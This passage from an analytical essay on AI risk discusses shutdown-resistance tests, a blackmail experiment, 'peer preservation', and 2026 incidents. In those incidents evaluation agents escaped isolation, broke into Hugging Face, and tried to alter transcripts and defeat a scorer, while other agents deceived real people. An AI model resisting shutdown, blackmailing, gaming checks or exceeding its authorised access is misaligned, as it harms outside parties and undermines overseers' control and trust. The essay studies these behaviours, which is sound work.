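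Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to clear up the remaining ambiguity. According to BlueDot, which hosted a one-week attempt to replicate the Palisade test, they concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did. Thorstad reports that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the DeepMind team told them they could shut themselves down by asking for the next problem. He says they also stopped resisting when the team explained that it was asking them to shut down because they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

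This last result is strong evidence against a wish to survive, at least in this test. A model that feared its own end should have resisted more on learning that the end was permanent. The result is weaker evidence against a goal of finishing the task. An employee might ignore a fire drill to finish a report, then leave at once when the manager says the drill comes first. The employee was trying to finish the report all along, but the manager's instruction outweighed that goal.

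Whether a one-sentence instruction can outweigh the goal still matters a great deal for safety. If it can, people have an easy way to control the system, provided they think of the right instruction beforehand. An instruction about shutdown might not stop the same model from getting around a password or a spending limit.

Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from these tests. The models weren't doing anything harmful, so nobody learned whether they would resist shutdown to continue causing serious harm. This was also one study of one task, and once the researchers told the models to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He suggests that the results from the other twelve models might even count against widespread resistance. That seems right for models clearly instructed to comply, but less so for models without such an instruction, since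 o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most of the runs that lacked it.

### Stories about machines

Another experiment gives more support to the idea that models imitate human writing. As Thorstad recounts, Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A reader of thrillers would expect a threat like this after reading the emails, and a model trained on human writing might make it only because it fits the story.

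Unlike the maths tests, this experiment is hard to explain by a drive to complete tasks. Most of the models Anthropic tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement system would share their aims. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic's researchers thought the behaviour probably had several causes, including faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. Nobody had told the models to accept replacement, so the experiment doesn't contradict DeepMind's result, but it does mean that self-preservation can't be ruled out in general.

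Fortune (2026) described University of California research on "peer preservation", the researchers' term for models acting to prevent the shutdown of other models. The behaviour was more common when a model had information that other models existed in the scenario. One suggested cause is that human writing contains many examples of people protecting their families, and even strangers. The researchers also suggest that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity with other AIs.

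Imitation might explain where a tendency comes from, but not how it works now. A person who learns chess by copying old games may still play to win. To test whether a model makes a threat to achieve a goal or only to continue the plot, researchers could make the emails less like a thriller while keeping the threat useful to the model, then restore the original emails but make the threat useless. A model that was only continuing the plot would still make the useless threat.

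### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data the software protects. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

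OpenAI let investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning agents wrote down as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files they left for one another on an improvised message board. This is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession because the agents wrote most of it before they acted and not in reply to an angry user.

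ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are unsolvable because nobody can break into the software through the specified flaw. Agents given such tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce a correct flag without using the flaw. But OpenAI had told them that other approaches would fail, and they expected from a paper about the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They therefore looked for ways to replace the software with an easier version, alter their transcripts or interfere with the scoring. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face while looking for clues.

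Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers to the test and didn't know that they were hacking. METR's later findings differ on both points. Its investigators used an AI system to label the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
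| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels suggest that about 60 of the 100 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check the labels closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced them, was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but could not rule this out.

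Many agents also wrote that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, so it should continue. Unclear instructions can't explain these cases. The impossible tasks did give the agents incompatible instructions, to break in and to use only the specified flaw, but an agent could have followed the second by reporting failure.

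The agents' mistake about the scorer is some of the best evidence that they were pursuing a goal. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents spent days trying to defeat, so they could have passed by submitting the flag they already had. An analyst could make sense of this by assuming that they were trying to pass and knowing what they expected the scorer to do. Dennett's intentional stance is supposed to offer this kind of advantage. The explanation came afterwards, but researchers could test it by telling new agents that nobody will check their transcripts. If the explanation is right, most of them should submit the flag and stop.

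The agents also changed their approach when something blocked them. When Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as automated, several looked for workarounds. One agent that had coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it had to break into, but it seemed to lose interest once other agents found no connection. We would expect this if the attack was only a means to an end, although this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

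Many agents did the opposite of what a survival drive would predict. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own attempts or end their runs, because the results would help others to cheat. One agent went ahead after another had asked it to accept "permadeath". Many of the volunteers had little time left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they were risking little of their score. They would still have had a lot to lose if they had valued their own continued existence.

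Training may explain this willingness to help more simply than a human-like motive such as loyalty, since one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Judging by the messages, the agents also don't seem to have had a general aversion to harming each other, because some put heavy pressure on reluctant agents to go through with experiments that might end those agents' runs. Imitation of how excited people write probably explains some of the wording, such as "OH MY GOD!" from an agent that had found the message board. That phrase doesn't help to explain why the agent then spent its time studying a scorer.

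Some agents also limited what they would do to get a passing score. One refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another wanted to email a real researcher for access to some data and asked the other agents first. One of them objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent dropped the idea. But such restraint was rare. An automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none did.

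### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem later the same month. On 28 July, it noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber-security evaluation. In 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts were unsuccessful and that AISI knew of no resulting harm.

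Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber-safety filters, so they didn't have to escape from anything. Of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Some of the actions involved sending malicious files to real people or leaving behind accounts that later agents could use. AISI called one sequence by Mythos 5 its clearest example yet of an agent acting in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

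AISI gave the agents their starting goal, which was to solve a security challenge. This outline doesn't require malice towards the people the agents targeted. An agent that treats a person as one more possible route to a solution might deceive that person much as it would try a different command. Sustained activity suggests persistence, but a count of 19 actions doesn't show how often an agent switched to a new approach because an old one had failed. The METR transcripts are much better evidence of that.

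AISI found no such action in 112 of the 122 runs. This suggests that a task and an internet connection weren't enough to produce the behaviour every time, and that it also depended on the model and the circumstances of the run. These totals can't be used to calculate a rate for each model without knowing how many runs each one had. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI asked people to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance".

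### Evaluation, training and deployment

In 2025 Mueller said that behaviour of this kind had not appeared in the products customers use. Both July incidents happened during evaluations, so on their own they don't refute him. Evaluators may give agents unusually hard tasks and remove safeguards that customers would have. OpenAI's agents also had plenty of time, and some ran for days.

ExploitGym's impossible tasks may have encouraged the behaviour, but OpenAI had already seen it before the evaluation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company found the behaviour had emerged in the research environment more than two months before the intrusion, and that it reflected a failure of alignment as much as of security. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*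 (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several warnings and that its agents accessed other outside systems.

The difference between a test model and a product is less clear than Mueller's statement suggests. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5 per cent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, although OpenAI had turned off the model's cyber-security filters for the evaluation. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It has an interest in saying so, but METR also thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, though it didn't investigate this.

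If they are right, customers are safer mainly because the filters stop such actions, not because the model never attempts them. Mueller's statement could then be true of GPT-5.6 Sol as a product but misleading about the model itself. It would also be little comfort to anyone who used the model for work that the filters don't cover.

Deployed agents have already done some milder things of this sort, as in the PocketOS and Replit deletions. If Mueller meant any case in which an agent crosses a limit while trying to finish its work, his statement no longer holds after the PocketOS deletion. If he meant resistance to shutdown, neither case contradicts him, because nobody was trying to switch those agents off.

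### Goals that end with the task

In both July incidents, everything the agents did followed from a goal that people had given them. METR's transcripts show agents adding many intermediate goals, such as learning how the scorer worked. Some of these were only loosely connected to the original task, and agents often joined the attack just to see whether they could find something useful. But there is no evidence that any agent had the goal of passing ExploitGym before OpenAI assigned it, or would have kept trying to learn about the scorer when later given an unrelated task.

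The agents' work could nevertheless outlast a single agent. One agent passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and more time, and the newer one continued the project. This continuity came from the notes and the shared task, so it doesn't show that either agent had a lasting goal. Message boards have also appeared in run after run since May, but that doesn't show lasting goals either. Training may have given the models a general habit of looking for help and getting around obstacles, which each agent then applied to whatever task it had.

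Researchers looking for evidence of a lasting goal would need to give the same system unrelated tasks and see whether it kept sacrificing success at them for some other result. The METR investigation wasn't designed to do this. It also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both questions, including whether a developer's planned fixes would address the root cause.

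Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that their argument doesn't require agents to have lasting goals. If every new agent works out that more access would help with its current task, people will face the same behaviour repeatedly, even though each agent's goal disappears when its run ends. The sceptic's best answer is that people choose those tasks and can attach limits to them. In the Palisade tests, a clear enough limit nearly always worked. But in the Hugging Face attack, agents recognised the limit in their own written reasoning, and most of them carried on.

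## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

An agent that ignores a limit can do only as much harm as its abilities and access allow. Many accounts of AI risk nevertheless assume that a machine far better at reasoning than people will end up with more power than people. Critics think this assumption needs an argument and rarely gets one.

### Four ways to exceed people

A machine could reason better than any person, think faster, run as many copies at once, or control more resources, such as money, equipment, passwords and people who do what it asks. The word "superintelligence" does not distinguish between these advantages. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates quality, speed and numbers, but a reader who pictures one brilliant mind can easily picture it as rich and well connected too. An argument that a machine with one of these advantages would also have another needs a further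 premise.

| More of this | Gives more of this | Only if |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of reasoning | Resources | People hand them over, or fail to stop the machine from taking them |
| Speed | Early results | The work doesn't have to wait for people, experiments or deliveries |
| Copies | Output | The copies can divide the work and don't all make the same mistake |
| Copies | Quality of reasoning | A good answer is easy to recognise once one copy has found it |
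| Resources | Quality of reasoning | Extra computing power still buys improvement |

In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Adding voters helps little if most of them can't recognise the best move when somebody suggests it. Adding people helps much more in a search for a lost password, because anyone can see whether a guess opens the file.

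Definitions of intelligence can obscure the difference between reasoning and resources. In the online discussion *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, one participant says that a billion dollars would greatly increase their ability to achieve goals without making them any more intelligent. Another replies that Legg and Hutter's measure rightly leaves out wealth, because an agent brings only its reasoning to each environment. Both are right, but the measure covers a vast range of environments, and we live in just one, where some agents start with a billion dollars and others with nothing. We therefore couldn't tell from an agent's high score whether it would win here.

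### Why critics separate intelligence from power

Rao used the bus timetable to warn against judging a planner by how many moves ahead it lists. He also objects to judging a model by its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. He compares such reasoning to treating the fact that things range from solids to clouds of vapour as evidence for ghosts.

Looking further ahead brings a machine more power only if it also predicts more accurately or revises its plan after each surprise. A chess program knows exactly what the board will look like after any move, but predictions about the world often fail. If each step of a plan turns out as predicted 90 per cent of the time, a 10-step plan goes as predicted about 35 per cent of the time and a 30-step plan about 4 per cent. With 99 per cent accuracy at each step, the 30-step plan would go as predicted about 74 per cent of the time. Real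 planners do revise their plans, but the number of moves they look ahead doesn't measure how well they do it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to behave much like earlier technologies, think intelligence is the wrong property to study. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to their work, quotes them as saying that "what is at stake is power", by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. If a model finds software flaws ten times as fast as an expert, an expert with the same model may find them just as fast as the model does. But people with AI can match AI alone only if they can use its answers without slowing it down. If the model finishes its work in a second and a person needs an hour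 to check it, companies will be tempted to skip the check.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance makes some error unavoidable in these fields, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets.

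Suppose the available evidence gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning, and a good human team forecasts 65 per cent. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. The team can expect a score of 0.2125. A perfect reasoner with the same evidence would forecast 70 per cent and could expect 0.21, which is only about 1 per cent better. But a machine that read every local newspaper might find evidence that moved the chance to 95 per cent, and 0.21 would then no longer be the best expected score.

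The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid progress in AI, sees no reason to put the limit of ability at the human level. In 1980, people would have taken professional pundits to be the limit of forecasting. In 2010 they would have chosen individual "superforecasters", people with unusually good records, and in 2020 teams of them. This history is a good reason to distrust any confident claim about where the limit lies. It doesn't show how much room for improvement is left, and the AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much in forecasting.

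The evidence on persuasion has moved against Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This suggests that AI can surpass the best human persuaders. The study doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests, because people who donate aren't necessarily doing that.

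The AI Futures Project also defends the general idea that one mind can be much more intelligent than another. It admits that the question of whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein may have no answer, but says that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and that nobody could predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject any single scale, could accept a comparison this lopsided. It is less clear what the comparison shows about power, since most of what Mozart could do and a shrew could not also depended on instruments, paper and other people.

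Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power depends mainly on other people. He says that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many fields would make Stalin the most intelligent person in history. Patel thinks that leaders like Donald Trump have power because very many people accept the authority of their governments. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated firms to win by ordinary competition, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone else. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* makes a similar point about politicians, but warns against concluding that intelligence doesn't help people succeed, since even popular YouTubers have to outthink their rivals.

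These examples compare humans with one another, but the gap in intelligence between humans and a future machine might be much larger. Height may be a poor predictor of who scores most among professional basketball players, but it would be a good one if half the players were children. A commenter on Patel's essay adds that no human combines a great physicist's knowledge with a successful politician's feel for people, and that nobody can run thousands of cooperating copies of themselves. The commenter concludes that a system with these abilities would gain control over the physical world, but only if people gave it the opportunity. By adding that condition, the commenter concedes much of what Patel says about trust and authority.

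### Whether the case for risk assumes omnipotence

Mueller's third objection in *Artificial General Intelligence* is that the case for catastrophic risk treats a highly intelligent machine as an all-powerful one. A real machine would need energy to run and physical equipment to affect the world, and it would face rival systems.

*The Power of Intelligence* observes that people often assume, without saying so, that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay that takes AI risk seriously, connects this assumption with Yudkowsky's idea that we can be confident a much more intelligent opponent will win even if we don't know how. The idea works for chess and Go, but applied to the whole world, it means that no safeguard could ever be a reason to expect the machine to fail, because the machine would always find a route that nobody had imagined.

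Defenders of the idea that greater intelligence brings greater power point out that someone in the tenth century, asked to list ways of cooling a room, would never have thought of air conditioning. Nintil answers that this person didn't know the relevant physics, whereas we roughly know the laws of nature. Even if we can't foresee the details of a hostile machine's plan, we can foresee that it would need resources and protection, and that it would probably begin with hacking, bribery and impersonation. If so, people can prepare for those steps.

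How much Mueller's limits constrain a machine depends on its task. The physical limit on computation is too high to matter. Bremermann's limit allows about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter, while a leading AI chip performs about 10^15 operations per second. Nintil expects heat, the movement of data and the properties of materials to limit computers long before they reach Bremermann's limit.

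Electricity is a more practical limit. If each running copy of a model needed one kilowatt, about as much as a microwave oven, 10,000 copies would need 10 megawatts, a small part of what a large data centre uses. A million copies would need a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A billion would need a thousand reactors, more than twice as many as the world has. The need for electricity would therefore not prevent a large hacking campaign, but it would make it hard for a machine to expand enormously without anyone noticing.

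Equipment matters most when the harm is physical. However well a machine reasons, it can't grow a virus without a laboratory or someone who has one, but it can delete a hospital's records using the hospital's existing computers.

Rival systems are the least predictable limit on an AI's power. A bank's AI might block an attacker of equal ability, but only if it guards the part of the bank under attack and can recognise the attack. If both sides use the same underlying model, they may overlook the same flaws, which would stop some attacks and let others through.

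### Enough power for a particular harm

These limits rule out omnipotence, but a system is dangerous if it has enough power to cause a particular harm. How much is enough depends on the target's defences. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, needed only one valid key.

Nintil examines how dangerous a machine would be without the more speculative powers. The essay assumes no advanced nanotechnology, no runaway self-improvement and no ability to manipulate people beyond that of the best human con artist. The machine has only fast reactions, an excellent memory and superior planning. Nintil still finds serious risks, and argues that the machine doesn't need every advantage, just as an army can be stronger overall without being better supplied, better armed and more motivated all at once. The essay also assumes that the machine has a hostile goal and that safety research has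 failed. It is therefore evidence about what such a machine could do, but leaves open whether anyone will build one with a hostile goal.

The power of Nintil's machine also depends on its surroundings. A small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one sent back to seventeenth-century London might not do much better. The machine is more dangerous in a society where customers can rent computing power fairly anonymously and people know one another largely through screens, because it can then pass for a person. Speed also matters, since a machine that took a year over every decision would pose little threat.

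A machine with money could pay people to do what it can't do itself, and they wouldn't have to know who was paying. People can also hand over power without being tricked. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. An official who approves whatever the system recommends has given up some authority, though taking advice doesn't by itself do that.

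All of these routes depend on people who could refuse to cooperate. A bank can check who owns an account, and a laboratory can ask who ordered a sample. Nintil concludes that the odds of an AI winning a conflict with humanity aren't fixed. It recommends working on alignment and also making society harder to attack, which would be pointless if an AI were omnipotent.

### Whether generality is a sharp threshold

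Such preparations are easier if AI improves gradually, because people can then see which harms are becoming possible. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, argues that it won't improve gradually. On this view, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. A system that gains it becomes far more capable and starts working differently, so safety methods that worked on its predecessors may fail. Ruthenis also thinks that nobody could build a machine that was brilliant at engineering but bad at scheming, because both skills would come from the same general ability.

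The model for this claim is Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer, given enough memory, carry out any computation that any other computer can. A system that falls just short of it can't. Ruthenis's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world has many levels, such as particles, cells and markets, and each follows rules unlike those of the level below.
2. No agent can hold the whole world in its mind, so it has to work with simplified models, and it can't know beforehand what kind of model the next problem will require.
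3. It therefore needs to be able to build any kind of model and to plan with whatever it has built.
4. A system either can do this or can't.

The main evidence comes from humans, who can work out sensible tactics for a new game after hearing its rules and before playing it. Ruthenis thinks that other animals learn only through direct experience. If general ability came in degrees, Ruthenis would expect animal minds to vary more and people to cope worse with unfamiliar subjects. Critics reply that early humans found most of the world as baffling as other animals did, and that people came to understand it through centuries of accumulated work.

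The fourth step is the hardest to defend. Real minds have limited memory and time, so they can differ greatly in their ability to build and use models, even if no model is beyond them in principle. One critic notes that people can reliably follow only tens of steps of conscious reasoning.

Turing-completeness is also a very low bar. Rule 110, a simple recipe for updating a row of black and white cells, meets it. Engineers passed this threshold decades ago, and have since combined general-purpose computers with planning programs in many ways without any sudden leap in capability. Ruthenis answers that these systems lack an algorithm that can plan with any new concept they invent. That may be true, but the threshold then depends on this extra algorithm, so the comparison with Turing-completeness no longer shows that the threshold is sharp. AIXI, the theoretical agent described earlier, plans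 with every model a computer could represent, but a critic observes that practical approximations to it haven't brought the improvements we would expect if Ruthenis were right.

As a compromise, another commenter suggests that general intelligence might behave like the sum a + ar + ar² + …. The sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. Steady improvement in general intelligence would likewise bring modest gains at first and then enormous ones. The curve would look like a threshold from a distance, but people watching closely would get some warning.

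Even if Ruthenis is right about the threshold, crossing it wouldn't be enough to give a machine great power. Humans have crossed it, on this account, and an ordinary person can't take over the world. Defenders can reply that a machine could also work faster than a person and run as many copies. But then much of its power would come from its speed and the number of copies, which might matter even if there were no threshold.

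### Ten thousand ordinary experts

Copies of a model could do a great deal of work without any of them being a genius. If 10,000 copies each worked exactly as well and as fast as a competent engineer, around the clock, they would together work 1,680,000 hours a week, as much as 42,000 people on 40-hour weeks.

Whether they finish a project quickly depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Engineers calculate this with Amdahl's law:

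Speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

- s is the share of the work that has to happen one step after another.
- N is the number of copies.

If s is 5 per cent, a project that would take one copy 100 weeks contains 5 weeks of sequential work. The copies can divide the other 95 weeks of work among themselves, but they cannot shorten the 5 sequential weeks.

| Copies | Speed-up over one copy | Time for the project |
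|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 weeks |
| 10 | 6.9 | 14.5 weeks |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.0 weeks |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.1 weeks |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 weeks |

Sceptics can point out that going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 saves less than a week, and that no number of copies could make the project more than 20 times as fast. A rival company with 1,000 such workers would finish almost as soon. 10,000 copies could do 10,000 years of research in a year only if none of it had to happen in sequence.

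Defenders can point out that finishing two years of work in about five weeks is still alarming if the people responsible for safeguards need a year to respond. The limit also applies only to a single project. Copies looking for a way into 10,000 companies can work on all of them at once, while the rival with 1,000 workers can search only 1,000 at a time.

The sequential share can change too. If it consists of thinking, a model that thinks ten times as fast would finish the whole project in about half a week, but faster thinking doesn't help if it consists of waiting for cells to grow. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this kind of waiting, noting that self-driving cars took more than two decades because, for safety, developers could scale up each round of testing only a little beyond the last. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in months, so a machine that learned more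 from each mile would need fewer rounds. Better reasoning can therefore reduce the number of experiments, although each remaining experiment takes as long as before.

The copies might also all make the same mistake, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did when they spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had apparently never set up. Among forty-two thousand people, someone would probably have thought to test whether the check existed.

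### How much of the scale people have measured

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months apart. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

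This is direct evidence of rapid improvement in the quality of reasoning on such tasks. Projections beyond 16 hours extrapolate the trend past the point where anyone can currently check it. Reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours would take seven more doublings. METR's January figures imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate seven doublings would take about 20 months. At the more recent estimates of around four months per doubling, they would take 28 months.

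Completing a task half the time is also a modest standard. A model with a 50 per cent chance at each of ten tasks in a row would complete all ten about once in a thousand tries. If it could tell when it had failed and make up to five independent attempts at each task, it would complete all ten about 73 per cent of the time. Copies of the model can make those extra attempts cheaply, but this helps only where failure is easy to detect.

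AI's share of AI research matters because of Good's intelligence explosion, in which better machines design better machines. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work also doesn't measure speed. If a machine did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

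Outside tests suggest that some parts of research are harder to automate than others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and newer models may do better. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

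The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years of its 2025 essay. It doesn't predict a sudden jump, but warns that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep. How steep it becomes depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker. If the first doubling of ability took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, five doublings would take just under two years. If each took 25 per cent longer instead, five would take more than eight. Anthropic's figures show AI taking on more of the work, but to tell which of these paths it is on, researchers would also need to know how much harder each new improvement is to find.

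## Whether advanced AI risk differs in kind from other hazards

Several existing technologies could kill millions of people, and engineers and governments have found ways to manage most of them. The methods used for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors might also be enough for far more capable AI. Many writers on AI risk doubt this because they think advanced AI would have features that would make those methods fail.

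### The case for continuity

Rao's examples of AI harms include drones that kill more efficiently than guns, programs that misread X-rays, a faulty update that disables a whole fleet of cars, and trading algorithms that lose billions. He calls these normal engineering risks, meaning that people can handle them with the usual sorts of risk management. He puts collapsing bridges, chemical pollution and nuclear weapons in the same category. He grants that nuclear weapons could end the world, so a normal engineering risk in his sense can be enormous. He only denies that AI poses a new type of problem.

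Narayanan and Kapoor make a fuller case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to have large effects. But they think these effects will take decades, with people still in control and able to correct mistakes.

They expect slow adoption because a new ability has little effect until someone builds a product around it and organisations change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Those figures are two years old, but the reasons for caution in high-stakes work may last longer. Epic, a medical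 software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control by relying on audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the rule of least privilege, which gives each program access only to what it needs. They don't think people will do it by approving every decision, because the approver would either approve decisions without checking them or lose business to a less careful rival.

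Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence that unsafe practices get corrected from other industries. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Among self-driving car companies, Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while Waymo, which had a more cautious reputation, took the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to this difference.

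This is a good reason to expect failures to be corrected when they are visible and people can trace them to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media has been handled less well, because researchers still dispute what harm it causes and regulators have been slow to act. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. So even if AI follows the pattern of a past technology, that pattern may be a bad one.

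*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that gradual impact doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That is right, since an epidemic can also spread slowly at first. Sceptics can reply that the burden of proof lies with those who claim AI risk is different in kind. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, reports that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge. Its two authors have spent much of their careers on environmental risks and claim no expertise in AI. Their generalisation allows for exceptions, so the proposed differences still need checking.

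### How the normal-technology view has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Their larger clarification came in May 2026, when they wrote in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that slow adoption supports their view of jobs but not their view of misuse, because a criminal can use AI immediately even if companies need years to reorganise around it. Their optimism about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

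The newsletter went further that September, after the Hugging Face attack. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* holds that known methods would have prevented the attack, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. It calls for research, usable tools and changes in how AI companies organise themselves, and says the companies should be liable for what their agents do.

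This makes the claim of continuity more conditional. The 2025 essay described deception by AI as "a mere engineering problem", although an important one. By late 2026 the view was that control can keep pace if people invest enough in it. Someone who thinks AI poses a new type of danger could agree with that but doubt that people will invest enough.

### Trading systems and Rao's category

A writer with 18 years' experience in financial markets replied to Rao that his examples have too little in common. Bridges mostly fail one at a time, and a thermostat is simple enough for anyone to repair. In a trading organisation, by contrast, even senior managers may not understand how the organisation reaches decisions. Contracts link these organisations across countries, so a failure in one firm can cause losses somewhere unexpected, perhaps much later. Traders receive bonuses for measurable results,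 which gives them a reason to work around rules. When the financial system failed in 2008, people far outside finance suffered the effects for years.

The writer expects advanced AI to have similar features, because competition will push companies to deploy it widely and connect it to other systems. He concludes that aligning AI is not a normal engineering problem.

The features that his comparison finds in both AI and trading systems can't be new, because trading systems already exist and are on Rao's own list. But the comparison does make Rao's category much less reassuring. If the category includes thermostats, the financial crisis and nuclear war, calling AI an ordinary engineering risk gives almost no indication of whether engineers can cope with it.

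### A hazard that responds to defences

In the levee example, the opponent switched to another levee after a repair. Pathogens also respond to defences, but without foresight. Suppose one bacterium in a million happens to survive an antibiotic. The survivor divides, and after 20 doublings there are about a million resistant bacteria. Some species double every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, so this could take less than seven hours.

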